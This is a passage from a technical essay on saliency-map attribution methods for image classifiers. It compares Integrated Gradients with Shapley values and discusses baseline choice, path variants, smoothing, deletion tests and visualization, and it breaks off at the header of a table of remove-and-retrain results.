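### The Shapley value gives a different answer

The Shapley value, the best-known alternative, comes from the same branch of economics. It switches the features from their baseline values to their final values one at a time, credits each feature with the resulting change in the score, and averages these credits over every possible order.

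The two methods disagree about F = min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight path, x₂ is always three times x₁, so the minimum is always x₁. Integrated Gradients therefore gives x₁ the full score of 1 and x₂ nothing. For the Shapley value there are two orders. If x₁ changes first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ gets the credit of 1. If x₂ changes first, x₁ gets it. The average is 1/2 each. (Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and -1.5 for the same function at (5, 1), but this calculation gives 1/2 each there too.)

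Both answers are defensible. The first input limits the score, and a small change in x₂ would make no difference. But setting x₂ to 0 would remove the whole score, so its attribution of 0 does not show that the model could do without it. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy all the axioms from the 2017 paper, because the Shapley value is an average of path methods. Integrated Gradients is unique only among methods that use a single path. Sundararajan and Najmi relate the two by splitting each feature's change into many tiny steps and taking all the steps in random order, so that the features advance at almost the same rate. As the steps shrink, the random routes converge on the straight line, and for smooth functions the summed Shapley values of each feature's steps converge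 to its Integrated Gradients attribution.

Integrated Gradients takes less computation on images than the Shapley value does. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that switching them from black to their values in the photograph in just one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, compared with the 20 to 300 steps they usually needed for Integrated Gradients. The Shapley value also requires pictures that mix black pixels with pixels from the photograph, and these may be unlike anything in the training data. These are good practical reasons to use Integrated Gradients, but they do not show which method divides the score more fairly.

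### What a share does not say

An attribution is a single number for each feature, so it cannot show how the features work together. Three functions illustrate this. Each scores 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 1), and Integrated Gradients attributes 1/2 to each feature in all three.

| Function | Attributions | Score after setting one input to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 |
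| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 - ReLU(1 - x₁ - x₂) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |

The product needs both inputs, the average uses them independently, and the saturated function needs only one, but a heatmap would look the same for all three. Removing a pixel with a share of 1/2 would halve the score only for the average, so it would be a mistake to read the share as the effect of removing the pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features.

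The sign of an attribution can also mislead. Suppose the score is F = x(3 - x), with an input of x = 2 and a baseline of x = 0. The score is 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so the attribution is +2. This is the correct total change between the two points, but the score peaks at x = 1.5 and is already falling at x = 2, where the gradient is -1. Raising x to 2.1 lowers the score to 1.89. If the input is x = 3 instead, the score and the attribution are both 0 but the gradient is -3, so an attribution of zero does not mean that the score is insensitive to the feature.

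A large share of the attribution also does not mean that a feature is related to what the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical link with the target but help a model to cancel out noise. Suppose one measurement from a scan equals a sign of disease plus the brightness of the lamp, and another records only the lamp's brightness. A good model subtracts the second from the first. Integrated Gradients correctly gives the lamp reading a non-zero attribution, since the model uses it, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that the reading is a symptom.

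### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) shows that the difficulty with x(3 - x) is general. The paper concerns questions about how a model would behave if a feature had a slightly different value, such as whether an applicant's chance of getting a loan would rise if their income rose, or whether a watermark affects the diagnosis from an X-ray.

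The theorems cover every complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, under two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie outside the range of values in question, which for a black baseline means that the pixel is not itself almost black. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet this second condition.

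Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has that behaviour and that number as its attribution. With one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at F(x) - F(x′), and a rich family of models can have any score at the baseline x′ without changing the behaviour near x. For example, with a baseline of 0, the functions x and x(3 - x) both have an attribution of +2 at x = 2, although the first is rising there and the second is falling. A model could also match x(3 - x) near 2 but have a score of 5 at the baseline, which would change the attribution to -3.

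This gives "no better than random guessing" an exact meaning. A person sees an attribution of +2 and must say whether the score is rising or falling. If they answer "rising" with 70 percent probability, they are right 70 percent of the time for the rising model and 30 percent of the time for the falling one. The two rates add up to 100 percent, as they would for someone who ignored the map and tossed a weighted coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a better combination across all the models in the family, so discarding the signs or keeping only the largest values does not help.

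The guarantee concerns the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for trained networks than for the models in the proof. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues first consider the family of functions axⁿ - x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, for a certain range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope 25 to 50 percent of the time, so the problem is not rare, at least in this family.

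They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, chose 20 test examples and changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. They then checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the change in the output and identified the features that affected it most. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test. On some of the tabular datasets, simpler methods such as the plain gradient did much better.

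On the images, however, every method performed close to chance, including the plain gradient, so these results do not show that completeness or linearity caused the poor performance. The researchers also tested individual pixels, ten per image, but people usually read a heatmap by region. The theorems extend to groups of features, but the image experiment is weak evidence about how well reading by region works.

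The result does not cover every use of attributions. For a linear model, they show how the score responds to each feature. The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes because it does not depend on a distant baseline. The theorems also do not contradict completeness, so Integrated Gradients still correctly divides the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. The theorems apply when someone uses that division to answer a different question.

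One response is to give up the properties that the theorems require. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method for language models and proves that its scores are neither complete nor linear. The method only compares scores with one another, so adding the same constant to all of them changes their sum but nothing else. The theorems therefore do not apply to the method, but that alone does not make its scores reliable.

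*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) instead proposes a general standard: an explanation is informative only if it narrows down how the model could behave, beyond what the prediction itself reveals. A perfectly faithful explanation can still fail this test. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a separate limit. When features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels often are, equally good models can rank them in different orders, so no complete ranking can be both faithful to each model and stable across them.

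Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of stating the question precisely and running the model on many altered inputs. In their example, ten pixels contain a watermark, and the question is whether changing those pixels' values by 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. Assuming a limit on how steeply the score can change, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90 percent of the models that depend on the watermark, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method suits a developer who already suspects a particular small region.

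## How much does the map depend on the baseline and the path?

Two people can correctly run Integrated Gradients on the same photograph and network and get different maps because they chose different baselines. Attributions are relative to the baseline, and the axioms don't specify which one to use.

The map depends on the baseline even for a classifier as simple as F = x₁ + x₂. Suppose the picture has one black pixel (x₁ = 0) and one white pixel (x₂ = 1). The gradient is 1 for both pixels everywhere, so each pixel's attribution is its value minus its baseline value.

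| Baseline | Black pixel | White pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | -0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| White | -1 | 0 | -1 |

The picture has a score of 1 and the three baselines have scores of 0, 1 and 2, so completeness holds in every row. The white pixel accounts for the whole score when the baseline is black, and the black pixel accounts for the whole drop from 2 to 1 when the baseline is white.

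### The case for black, and the objections

Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black baseline partly because the classifier scores it near zero, so the attributions add up to almost the photograph's whole score. Black also represents an absence of signal, so any shapes in the map should come from the photograph.

The main objection to a black baseline is that black parts of an object get no attribution, because pixels that match the baseline always get zero. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a black beetle whose map leaves out the middle of the beetle and highlights the bright background. By completeness, the score has to be divided among the pixels that differ from the baseline, which are the bright ones. The map correctly compares the photograph with a black picture, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to know whether the network relies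 on the beetle.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example. Suppose a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a level of 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of 0, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0. The paper notes that the inventors of Integrated Gradients knew about this and considered it part of what a baseline means, since a missing feature should get no credit. But black pixels in an image can be a feature too, and a black baseline gives them no credit even when they matter to the classification.

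A near-zero score isn't enough to make an image a good baseline either. A photograph of a truck scores near zero for "beetle", but few people would use it as a baseline. A network may also confidently predict a class for an image that looks empty to a person. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, filled whole images with common stand-ins for missing pixels, and the classifier still predicted some class with confidence for most of the stand-ins.

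### Shifting the pixel values

The color of an all-zero baseline depends on how the pixel values are scaled. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a second network for the same digits on a scale from -1 to 0, adjusting the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks have the same weights, and their gradients and outputs are the same for corresponding pictures.

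With a baseline of zeros, the two networks got different maps. Zero is black on one scale and white on the other, so the image was compared with a different reference image in each case, as in the top and bottom rows of the table. When the researchers used the lowest value on each scale, which is black on both, the maps were identical.

They then shifted each pixel by a different amount, again adjusting the network to cancel the change. When the shifts formed a checkerboard, it appeared in the map with both the black and the zero baseline. When the shifts formed a hand-drawn cat, faint enough to leave the digit visible, the map showed a cat. The plain gradient was unaffected because it has no baseline.

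Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable saliency method should be input invariant, meaning that a shift in the input that doesn't affect the model shouldn't change the map. Integrated Gradients can meet this requirement if the user shifts the baseline too. Adding the cat from the experiment to both the picture and the baseline leaves the difference between them and all the gradients on the path unchanged, so the map stays the same. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it appears. The risk is still real in practice, because many programs subtract an average colour from each picture before classifying it, which makes a baseline of zeros the average colour rather than black.

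### Blurred, random and sampled baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives to a single colour, using a network called Inception V4:

- The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel value to its lowest or highest possible value, whichever is further from the photograph. No pixel can match its baseline, but the result resembles a negative of the photograph and so contains a lot of information about it.
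- A blurred copy looks to a person as if information is missing. But a pixel in a smooth area barely differs from its blurred value, so the map favours edges and fine texture.
- Uniform noise gives every pixel a random value. It doesn't consistently disadvantage any colour, but some pixels match their baseline by chance and drop out of the map.
- Gaussian noise adds random amounts to the photograph itself. With enough noise, it becomes much like the uniform baseline.

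Averaging over many random baselines reduces the chance gaps. Expected Gradients does this with real images from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of [(xᵢ - x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x - x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

For each term in Expected Gradients, the software picks a random training image x′ and a random position α on the path from that image to the photograph. The attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the average score of the training images, so the comparison is with typical training data. Expected Gradients needs more samples than a single-baseline method to reach the same accuracy. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), which presents a rival method, reports that Expected Gradients often overrates irrelevant background.

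Averaging over baselines doesn't always prevent a pixel from getting zero attribution because of its colour. If F = x₁ + x₂ and each pixel is black in half the training images and white in the other half, Expected Gradients gives the same attributions as a mid-grey baseline, so a mid-grey pixel gets zero. In a real network, the gradients differ between paths, so the positive and negative contributions rarely cancel exactly.

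The best choice can also depend on the type of image. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), compared maps with regions that people had marked. Their measure is the chance that a random pixel inside the marked region gets a higher rating than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for ordinary Integrated Gradients:

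| Images | Black | Black and white, averaged | Two random images, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs (Inception) | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| Open Images photographs | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| Retinas with diabetic retinopathy | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |

Random baselines scored highest on photographs and lowest on retinal images. Plausible-looking maps score higher on this measure, so even if one baseline had scored highest on both, that would not prove its maps were faithful to the classifier.

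### Where the speckle comes from

Maps of photographs often have isolated bright dots far from the object. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues trace some of these dots to gradients along the path. Where the score is flat, the pixels' contributions to a step add up to zero, but the individual contributions can still be large. Suppose two background pixels have gradients of 5 and -5, and both get brighter by 0.01 in one step. They contribute 0.05 and -0.05, although the score does not change.

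In one of the researchers' examples, the score hardly changed after the first 30 percent of the path, but the gradients stayed large to the end. Contributions from steps where the score is nearly flat often don't cancel, even over many steps, because gradients at different points on the path are correlated, so the same pixels keep receiving contributions of the same sign.

The researchers measured the effect with closed loops, which run from a photograph through two random points and back. A loop ends on the same image it started from, so they argue that each pixel's total attribution should be zero. Integrated Gradients gave totals that were not zero. With their own method, Guided Integrated Gradients, the mean squared total was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller, depending on the network.

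### Changing the path

Guided Integrated Gradients (Guided IG) starts at the baseline and computes the gradient for every pixel. It then takes the pixels that don't yet match the photograph and moves only the 10% with the smallest gradients towards their final values. It recomputes the gradients and repeats this until every pixel matches the photograph. Pixels with large gradients change later, so the path tends to avoid the regions that produce speckle.

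The method keeps completeness, implementation invariance and both sensitivity axioms, and it provably satisfies a form of symmetry. The original paper leaves additivity, which is part of linearity, for further study, but a small example shows that it fails. Take a baseline of (0, 0), an input of (1, 1), and the functions A = x₁x₂ + 10x₁ and B = -10x₁. For both functions, x₂ has the smaller absolute gradient and moves first. The attributions are 11 and 0 for A, and -10 and 0 for B, which add up to 1 and 0. But A + B is x₁x₂, for which the two inputs move together and get 1/2 each. Linearity requires these results to match, but they differ because the path depends on the model.

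On ImageNet photographs with a black baseline, Guided IG raised the agreement with marked regions from 0.655 to 0.712 for the Inception network. On retinal images it lowered the agreement from 0.833 to 0.619, below the 0.643 of a simple edge detector that doesn't use the model. The researchers raised it to 0.863 by forcing the path to meet the straight line at 20 points. A user therefore has to choose both the baseline and how far the path may stray from the straight line.

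Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG) instead follows a series of images from very blurred to sharp. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), one of whom also co-invented Integrated Gradients, introduced it in *Attribution in Scale and Space*. They say the method needs no separate baseline, though the user still chooses the maximum blur, and the attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the score of the most blurred image.

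Xu and colleagues set aside the symmetry argument for the straight-line path because it ignores where pixels are located. They rely instead on the axiom that blurring an image should only destroy features such as edges, never create them. A path that fades the image in from random noise violates this axiom, and they blame such paths for spurious spots in some maps.

Blur IG satisfies completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b), but a pixel's brightness can both rise and fall along its path. For example, a dark pixel inside a bright ring on a dark background gets brighter as the ring blurs into it, then darker as the whole patch fades. Blur IG therefore violates non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues used to rule out such paths.

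The path also affects which properties stand out. In a photograph of a baboon, a black baseline emphasised the light areas, a greyscale copy emphasised the pink face and bottom, and Blur IG emphasised the outline of the head and limbs. These maps are compatible because the one with the greyscale baseline shows what the colour added and the one with the blurred baseline shows what the detail added.

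In one of their examples, the network classified a carton as "eggnog". Blur IG highlighted the printed label, while Grad-CAM and ordinary Integrated Gradients highlighted the top. The network classified similar containers without the printed label as "water jug", which supports the Blur IG map in this case.

### Adding up regions

XRAI, the method from the beetle example, keeps the same path but changes how the attributions are interpreted. Its inventors had found that attributions for single pixels could be unreliable. They built functions of two pixels that peak when both values are 127 and fall sharply if either one changes. Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of the pixels an attribution of zero, because the function's behaviour far from the peak affected the sum. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, however, the attributions for "cat" added up to a positive number in the box around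 the cat and a negative number in the box around the dog, although both boxes contained pixels with positive and negative attributions.

XRAI divides the image into segments at six scales. It computes Integrated Gradients with a black and a white baseline, then repeatedly adds the segment with the highest attribution per unit of area to the highlighted region. The XRAI paper notes that a pixel's distances from black and from white always add up to the same amount, which gives every pixel an equal chance. But a pixel's differences from black and white have opposite signs, so they cancel for a mid-grey pixel, which still gets zero attribution in a linear model.

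The result ranks regions instead of dividing the score among pixels. A pixel that doesn't affect the model's output can therefore rank highly because of its neighbours. The segments also follow edges in the photograph, regardless of which features the model uses. Xu and colleagues say that this gives up faithfulness to gain visual coherence. In their tests on ImageNet, XRAI matched human-drawn boxes much better than its underlying pixel maps did, scoring 0.836 against 0.729 on the same kind of measure as before. On retinas, where lesions are small and don't form natural segments, it did slightly worse than the pixel maps, scoring 0.805 against 0.818.

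### Three variants from 2026

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages over baselines taken from the straight path, such as black, a dim copy of the photograph and a brighter copy. A run that starts at a given brightness includes only the gradients at higher brightnesses. If the starting points are spread evenly, a gradient at position α counts in a fraction α of the runs. The average is the same as one ordinary run with each gradient multiplied by α, so it takes no more computation.

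They prove that this cuts the variance caused by random noise in the gradients to a third. They confirmed the result on three functions of three variables, with 1,000 trials each, but did not test an image classifier. The attributions also shrink. For a linear model, they halve, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58 percent of its original value, so the noise grows by about 15 percent relative to the attributions.

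Saturation makes the loss larger. For 1 - ReLU(1 - x₁ - 2x₂), the attributions fall from 1/3 and 2/3 to 1/18 and 1/9. The new values add up to 1/6, which is the final score of 1 minus the average score of 5/6 along the path. The method gives the least weight to the dim images, where GoogLeNet's scores rose most, so lower variance is a poor reason to prefer it for photographs.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes the order in which the photograph appears. It uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between photograph and baseline into simple patterns, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. The patterns that account for most of the picture appear first and the fine detail last. The path doesn't depend on the model, so the method keeps completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b).

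However, the path does not move each pixel steadily. In a two-by-two picture with three white pixels, one black pixel and a black baseline, if the patterns appear one at a time, the black pixel rises to 0.45 before returning to 0, and the pixel diagonally opposite rises past 1 (white) to 1.17. A black pixel can therefore get a share of the attribution, which a straight path from black never allows, but the path no longer satisfies non-decreasing positivity.

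Kim and colleagues tested three networks on ImageNet and on datasets of pets and flowers. Their main measure is an insertion score minus a deletion score. The insertion test restores the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the model's score rises. On ImageNet, the new method raised the difference from 0.159 with ordinary Integrated Gradients to 0.342 for ResNet18, from 0.240 to 0.374 for VGG16, and from 0.192 to 0.378 for InceptionV3. Blur IG scored slightly lower than the new method, at 0.312, 0.326 and 0.347. The new method had the best result in seven of the nine combinations of network and dataset, and took about 16 percent longer than Integrated Gradients. The researchers stress that their proof concerns how well the patterns reconstruct the picture, not whether the map is faithful.

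*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) keeps the path but changes how the change in score at each step is split among the pixels. It weights them with a softmax of their squared gradients divided by a constant called the temperature. The weights at each step add up to 1, so completeness holds. But a softmax weight is never exactly zero, so the method can give credit to inputs the model ignores, which violates sensitivity (b). For F = 3x₁, with both inputs going from 0 to 1 and the recommended temperature of 3, x₁ gets about 2.86 and x₂ gets 0.14, although the model ignores x₂. The method also loses linearity, because doubling the model's score changes the weights.

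Across eleven networks, the method scored about the same as the best rival on insertion and deletion. It agreed with object outlines about 24 percent better than the next-best method and was about 47 times more stable when the researchers slightly altered the image. The stability figure should be read with caution, because a very high temperature would produce a very stable but useless map by giving every pixel nearly the same share. In the researchers' tests, the measured noise kept falling as the temperature rose, but the insertion and deletion results were best near a temperature of 3. Myana and colleagues warn that low noise and high stability do not guarantee a faithful map.

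| Method | What the attributions add up to | Linear? | Always zero for ignored pixels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Image score minus baseline score | Yes | Yes |
| Expected Gradients | Image score minus average baseline score | Yes | Yes |
| Blur IG | Image score minus score of the most blurred image | Yes | Yes |
| Guided IG | Image score minus baseline score | No | Yes |
| XRAI | Nothing fixed, since it ranks regions | No | No |
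| Path-Sampled | Image score minus average score on the path | Yes | Yes |
| Spectral | Image score minus baseline score | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy-Regularized | Image score minus baseline score | No | No |

### Can deletion tests choose the baseline?

The map with the best deletion score doesn't necessarily have the right baseline. A deletion test has to replace each deleted pixel with another value, and choosing that value raises the same question as choosing a baseline.

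For a linear model, the argument is circular. Replacing a pixel with black or white lowers the score by exactly the pixel's attribution under a baseline of that colour. Each baseline therefore gives the best ranking in the test that uses its own colour.

Picard and colleagues prove a broader version of this. For a linear model, if the test replaces pixels with zeros, occlusion, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients give the best rankings. If it adds uniform noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad give the best rankings. The noise changes a pixel by the same amount on average, whatever its value, so only the gradient matters.

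Real networks show the same dependence. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 photographs, and the methods' ranking on the deletion test changed considerably with the values that replaced the deleted pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared baselines on 1,000 photographs. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the test also blurred the deleted pixels. The 2026 rankings based on such scores may also depend on the replacements used.

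Insertion scores gave a steadier ranking, but Picard and colleagues attribute this to the fact that about 80 percent of the score came from images far from the training data. The test therefore mostly measured how the network handles unnatural pictures. Kim and colleagues also retrained networks after removing the top-ranked pixels, which lets a new network learn to ignore the replacement pixels. Their method did best there too, but retraining can make a correct map look wrong. If two features carry the same information and the original model uses only one, a retrained model can switch to the other.

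Picard and colleagues propose making a separate baseline image for each network. They adjust an image until the signals entering the network's last layer are all zero. These baselines removed information with less distortion than the standard choices. They also looked very different from one network to another, which suggests that no single image is uninformative to every network.

A deletion test is still useful once a developer has chosen what to compare the image with. To test how a prediction depends on a bright marker in an otherwise dark scan, the developer can sensibly use black as both the baseline and the replacement value, and the test can show whether the map ranks the marker's pixels correctly. For a dark lesion on bright tissue, the colour of healthy tissue would be a better choice for both.

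## Does smoothing make a map more accurate, or only cleaner?

Even with a carefully chosen baseline, an Integrated Gradients map of a photograph often looks speckled. Kapishnikov and colleagues tried to remove the speckle by changing the path. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead averages the maps of many copies of the photograph, each with different random noise added. The averaged map looks cleaner, but it isn't necessarily a more accurate account of the classifier.

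### How SmoothGrad works

The smoothed map is

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ M(x + εₖ), for k = 1, 2, …, n

Here M(x) is the map for image x, and εₖ is the k-th noise sample, with a separate random value for each pixel value. The noise follows a bell curve centred on zero. In the original version M is the plain gradient, but it can be any gradient-based map, including an Integrated Gradients map.

The user sets the amount of noise and the number of copies. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation, σ, of 10 to 20 percent of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values. For an image with values from 0 to 255, that is about 26 to 51, so the grain is easy to see. They saw little further change in the maps beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies and 50 path steps for each, a smoothed Integrated Gradients map requires 2,500 gradient computations.

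Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare the maps with, so they judged them by eye, checking whether the highlights lay on the object and whether the maps for two objects in the same picture differed. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Combining SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients also gave more coherent maps than Integrated Gradients alone.

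These are judgements of how plausible the maps look. The researchers also chose the recommended noise level by eye, and they note that the best level varies from image to image. If someone adjusts the noise until the map looks right, its appearance isn't evidence that it is faithful.

### Why averaging can help

Smilkov and colleagues suspect that the speckle comes from gradients that fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. They moved in small steps between two images that a person could not tell apart. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably.

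A function with one input shows how this can happen:

f(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(1000x)

The sine term is a ripple that never moves f more than 0.01 away from the straight line f = x. But the ripple is so narrow that it dominates the gradient, which is

1 + 10 × cos(1000x)

The gradient therefore swings between -9 and 11, and a plain gradient map would depend almost entirely on where x lies on the ripple.

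The ripple repeats every 0.0063, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 spreads the samples over several peaks and troughs. Averaging over all possible values of this noise multiplies the cosine term by e^(-50), or about 2 × 10^(-22), which leaves a slope of 1. An average of 50 random samples would still typically be off by about 1, and reducing the typical error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 samples.

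SmoothGrad's slope of 1 predicts the effect of larger changes better than the plain gradient does, but the plain gradient is more accurate for very small ones. At x = 0 the gradient is 11, and raising x by 0.0001 raises f by about 0.0011, as the gradient predicts. Raising x by 0.1 raises f by about 0.095, which is much closer to the 0.1 predicted by a slope of 1 than to the 1.1 predicted by the gradient.

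Integrated Gradients already averages out this ripple. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the average gradient along the path is 1.008, which equals the change in f. But in an image, the contributions of individual pixels often don't cancel along the path, so speckle remains for SmoothGrad to remove.

### What the average describes

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of an image. This average equals the gradient of the copies' average score, so SmoothGrad describes a blurred version of the model, in which each image's score is the average score of its noisy copies.

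Smoothing can create sensitivity that the model lacks. The saturated function 1 - ReLU(1 - x) is flat above x = 1, so its gradient at x = 1.1 is 0. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, about 31 percent of the samples fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so SmoothGrad returns about 0.31. At x = 2 almost no samples fall below 1, and SmoothGrad returns practically 0, as the plain gradient does. Smoothing a plain gradient therefore doesn't solve saturation.

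Smoothing also changes what an Integrated Gradients map adds up to. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that an image's attributions add up to its score minus the baseline's score, a property called completeness. Smoothing averages the attributions for several noisy copies of the image, so the result adds up to the copies' average score minus the baseline's score. Suppose a photograph scores 0.95, its noisy copies score 0.70 on average, and the baseline scores 0.05. The smoothed attributions add up to 0.65 instead of 0.90, the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's.

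The speckle may also reflect how the network works, as Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that it often does. They trained networks that differed only in how sharply their ReLUs bend, and those with gentler bends had cleaner plain gradient maps. This suggests that much of the speckle comes from abrupt changes in the function the network computes.

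They measured how fine the detail was in each map, and used the difference from the plain gradient's map to estimate how far a method departs from the original network. In a simple ReLU network trained on ten classes of photographs, SmoothGrad reduced the fineness by 27 percent, while Integrated Gradients changed it by less than 2 percent. For ResNet50, a larger standard network, the figures were about 6 and 4 percent, respectively. For a vision transformer, which has a different design, both were below 1 percent.

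The plain gradient gets a perfect result on this measure by definition, even though saturation can make it useless as an attribution. A small difference shows that Integrated Gradients is about as grainy as the plain gradient, but it doesn't prove that its shares are right. The figures show that the same smoothing procedure removes much more detail from some networks' maps than from others'.

### Choices in drawing the map

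The way software draws a map can also change the impression it gives, even when the attributions stay the same.

A map can keep the sign of each value or show only its absolute value. Smilkov and colleagues found signs useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but got clearer maps of photographs from absolute values. A white ball on a dark background might have positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, although the network recognises a ball in both. Absolute values treat the two alike, but they also hide which evidence counts against the class. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) recommends showing experts both signs at first, in different colours, and leaving out the negative values only if they mostly repeat the positive ones, for example along the other side of the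 same edge.

Another choice is the brightness scale. A few pixels usually have far larger attributions than the rest, so if the brightest colour stands for the largest value, nearly everything else looks black. In the fireboat photograph, such a map showed little more than the top 500 pixels, which held only 7.7 percent of the total absolute attribution. To see 75 percent of the positive attribution, a viewer would have to make out pixels 25 times weaker than the strongest. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, those pixels are at about 10, which is hard to tell from black.

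The usual remedy is to cap the values at the 99th percentile, so the top 1 percent of pixels all get the brightest colour. In the fireboat example, this made the weaker pixels visible by raising them to a level of about 50. The viewer can no longer tell the strongest pixels apart, but sees far more of the map. On a retinal photograph, the uncapped map did not show many of the small haemorrhages that doctors look for. Two eye doctors preferred a version with capped values.

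The same researchers also fill small holes in the map and delete isolated dots. They warn that this tidying would hide real evidence if the network relied on a texture that looks like noise. They also worry that a display designed to match what people expect could encourage confirmation bias.

Multiplying a gradient map by the image can add edges that come from the image alone. Suppose a photograph is half white and half black, and the gradient is 0.1 at every pixel. After multiplication, the white half has a value of 0.1 and the black half 0, so the map has a sharp edge that the gradient lacked. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline includes this multiplication, so a crisp outline in its map is weak evidence that the network detects the outline.

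Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how drawing style affects people's judgments of saliency maps. They showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps in one of three styles: heatmaps, contour lines or masks that showed or hid each part of the picture. For each image, participants saw nine versions with different display settings and selected those that captured the object well. One participant accepted six heatmaps of a polar bear, while another accepted only three masks made from the same map. As the fit between map and object improved, approval rose nearly twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. People were also more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. The study measured whether a map seemed to fit an object, and that impression can change even when the model and the attributions stay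 the same.

### Remove and retrain

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) looked for a way to test saliency maps that doesn't depend on how the maps look. They showed how badly unnatural images can distort an ordinary deletion test. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on equally damaged images reached 63.5 percent, so most of the drop occurred because the first network hadn't been trained on such images.

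Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains a new network each time:

1. Make a map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the map highlights the informative pixels, accuracy should fall sharply. Hooker and colleagues trained five ResNet-50 networks for each condition and compared the maps with a random ranking and a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the model.

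They also tested two variants of SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the attributions from each noisy copy before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Suppose one pixel has attributions of 3 and -3 in two noisy copies, and another has 1 and 1. SmoothGrad gives them 0 and 1, SmoothGrad-Squared gives 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives 9 and 0. The variants can therefore reverse SmoothGrad's ranking.

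The table shows accuracy in percent on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, and Food-101, a set of food photographs. With no pixels removed, accuracy was 66.7 percent on Birdsnap and 84.5 percent on Food-101. The last two columns come from a companion test that keeps only the highest-ranked pixels, so a good map should preserve accuracy.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Food-101, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept | Food-101, only top 10% kept |
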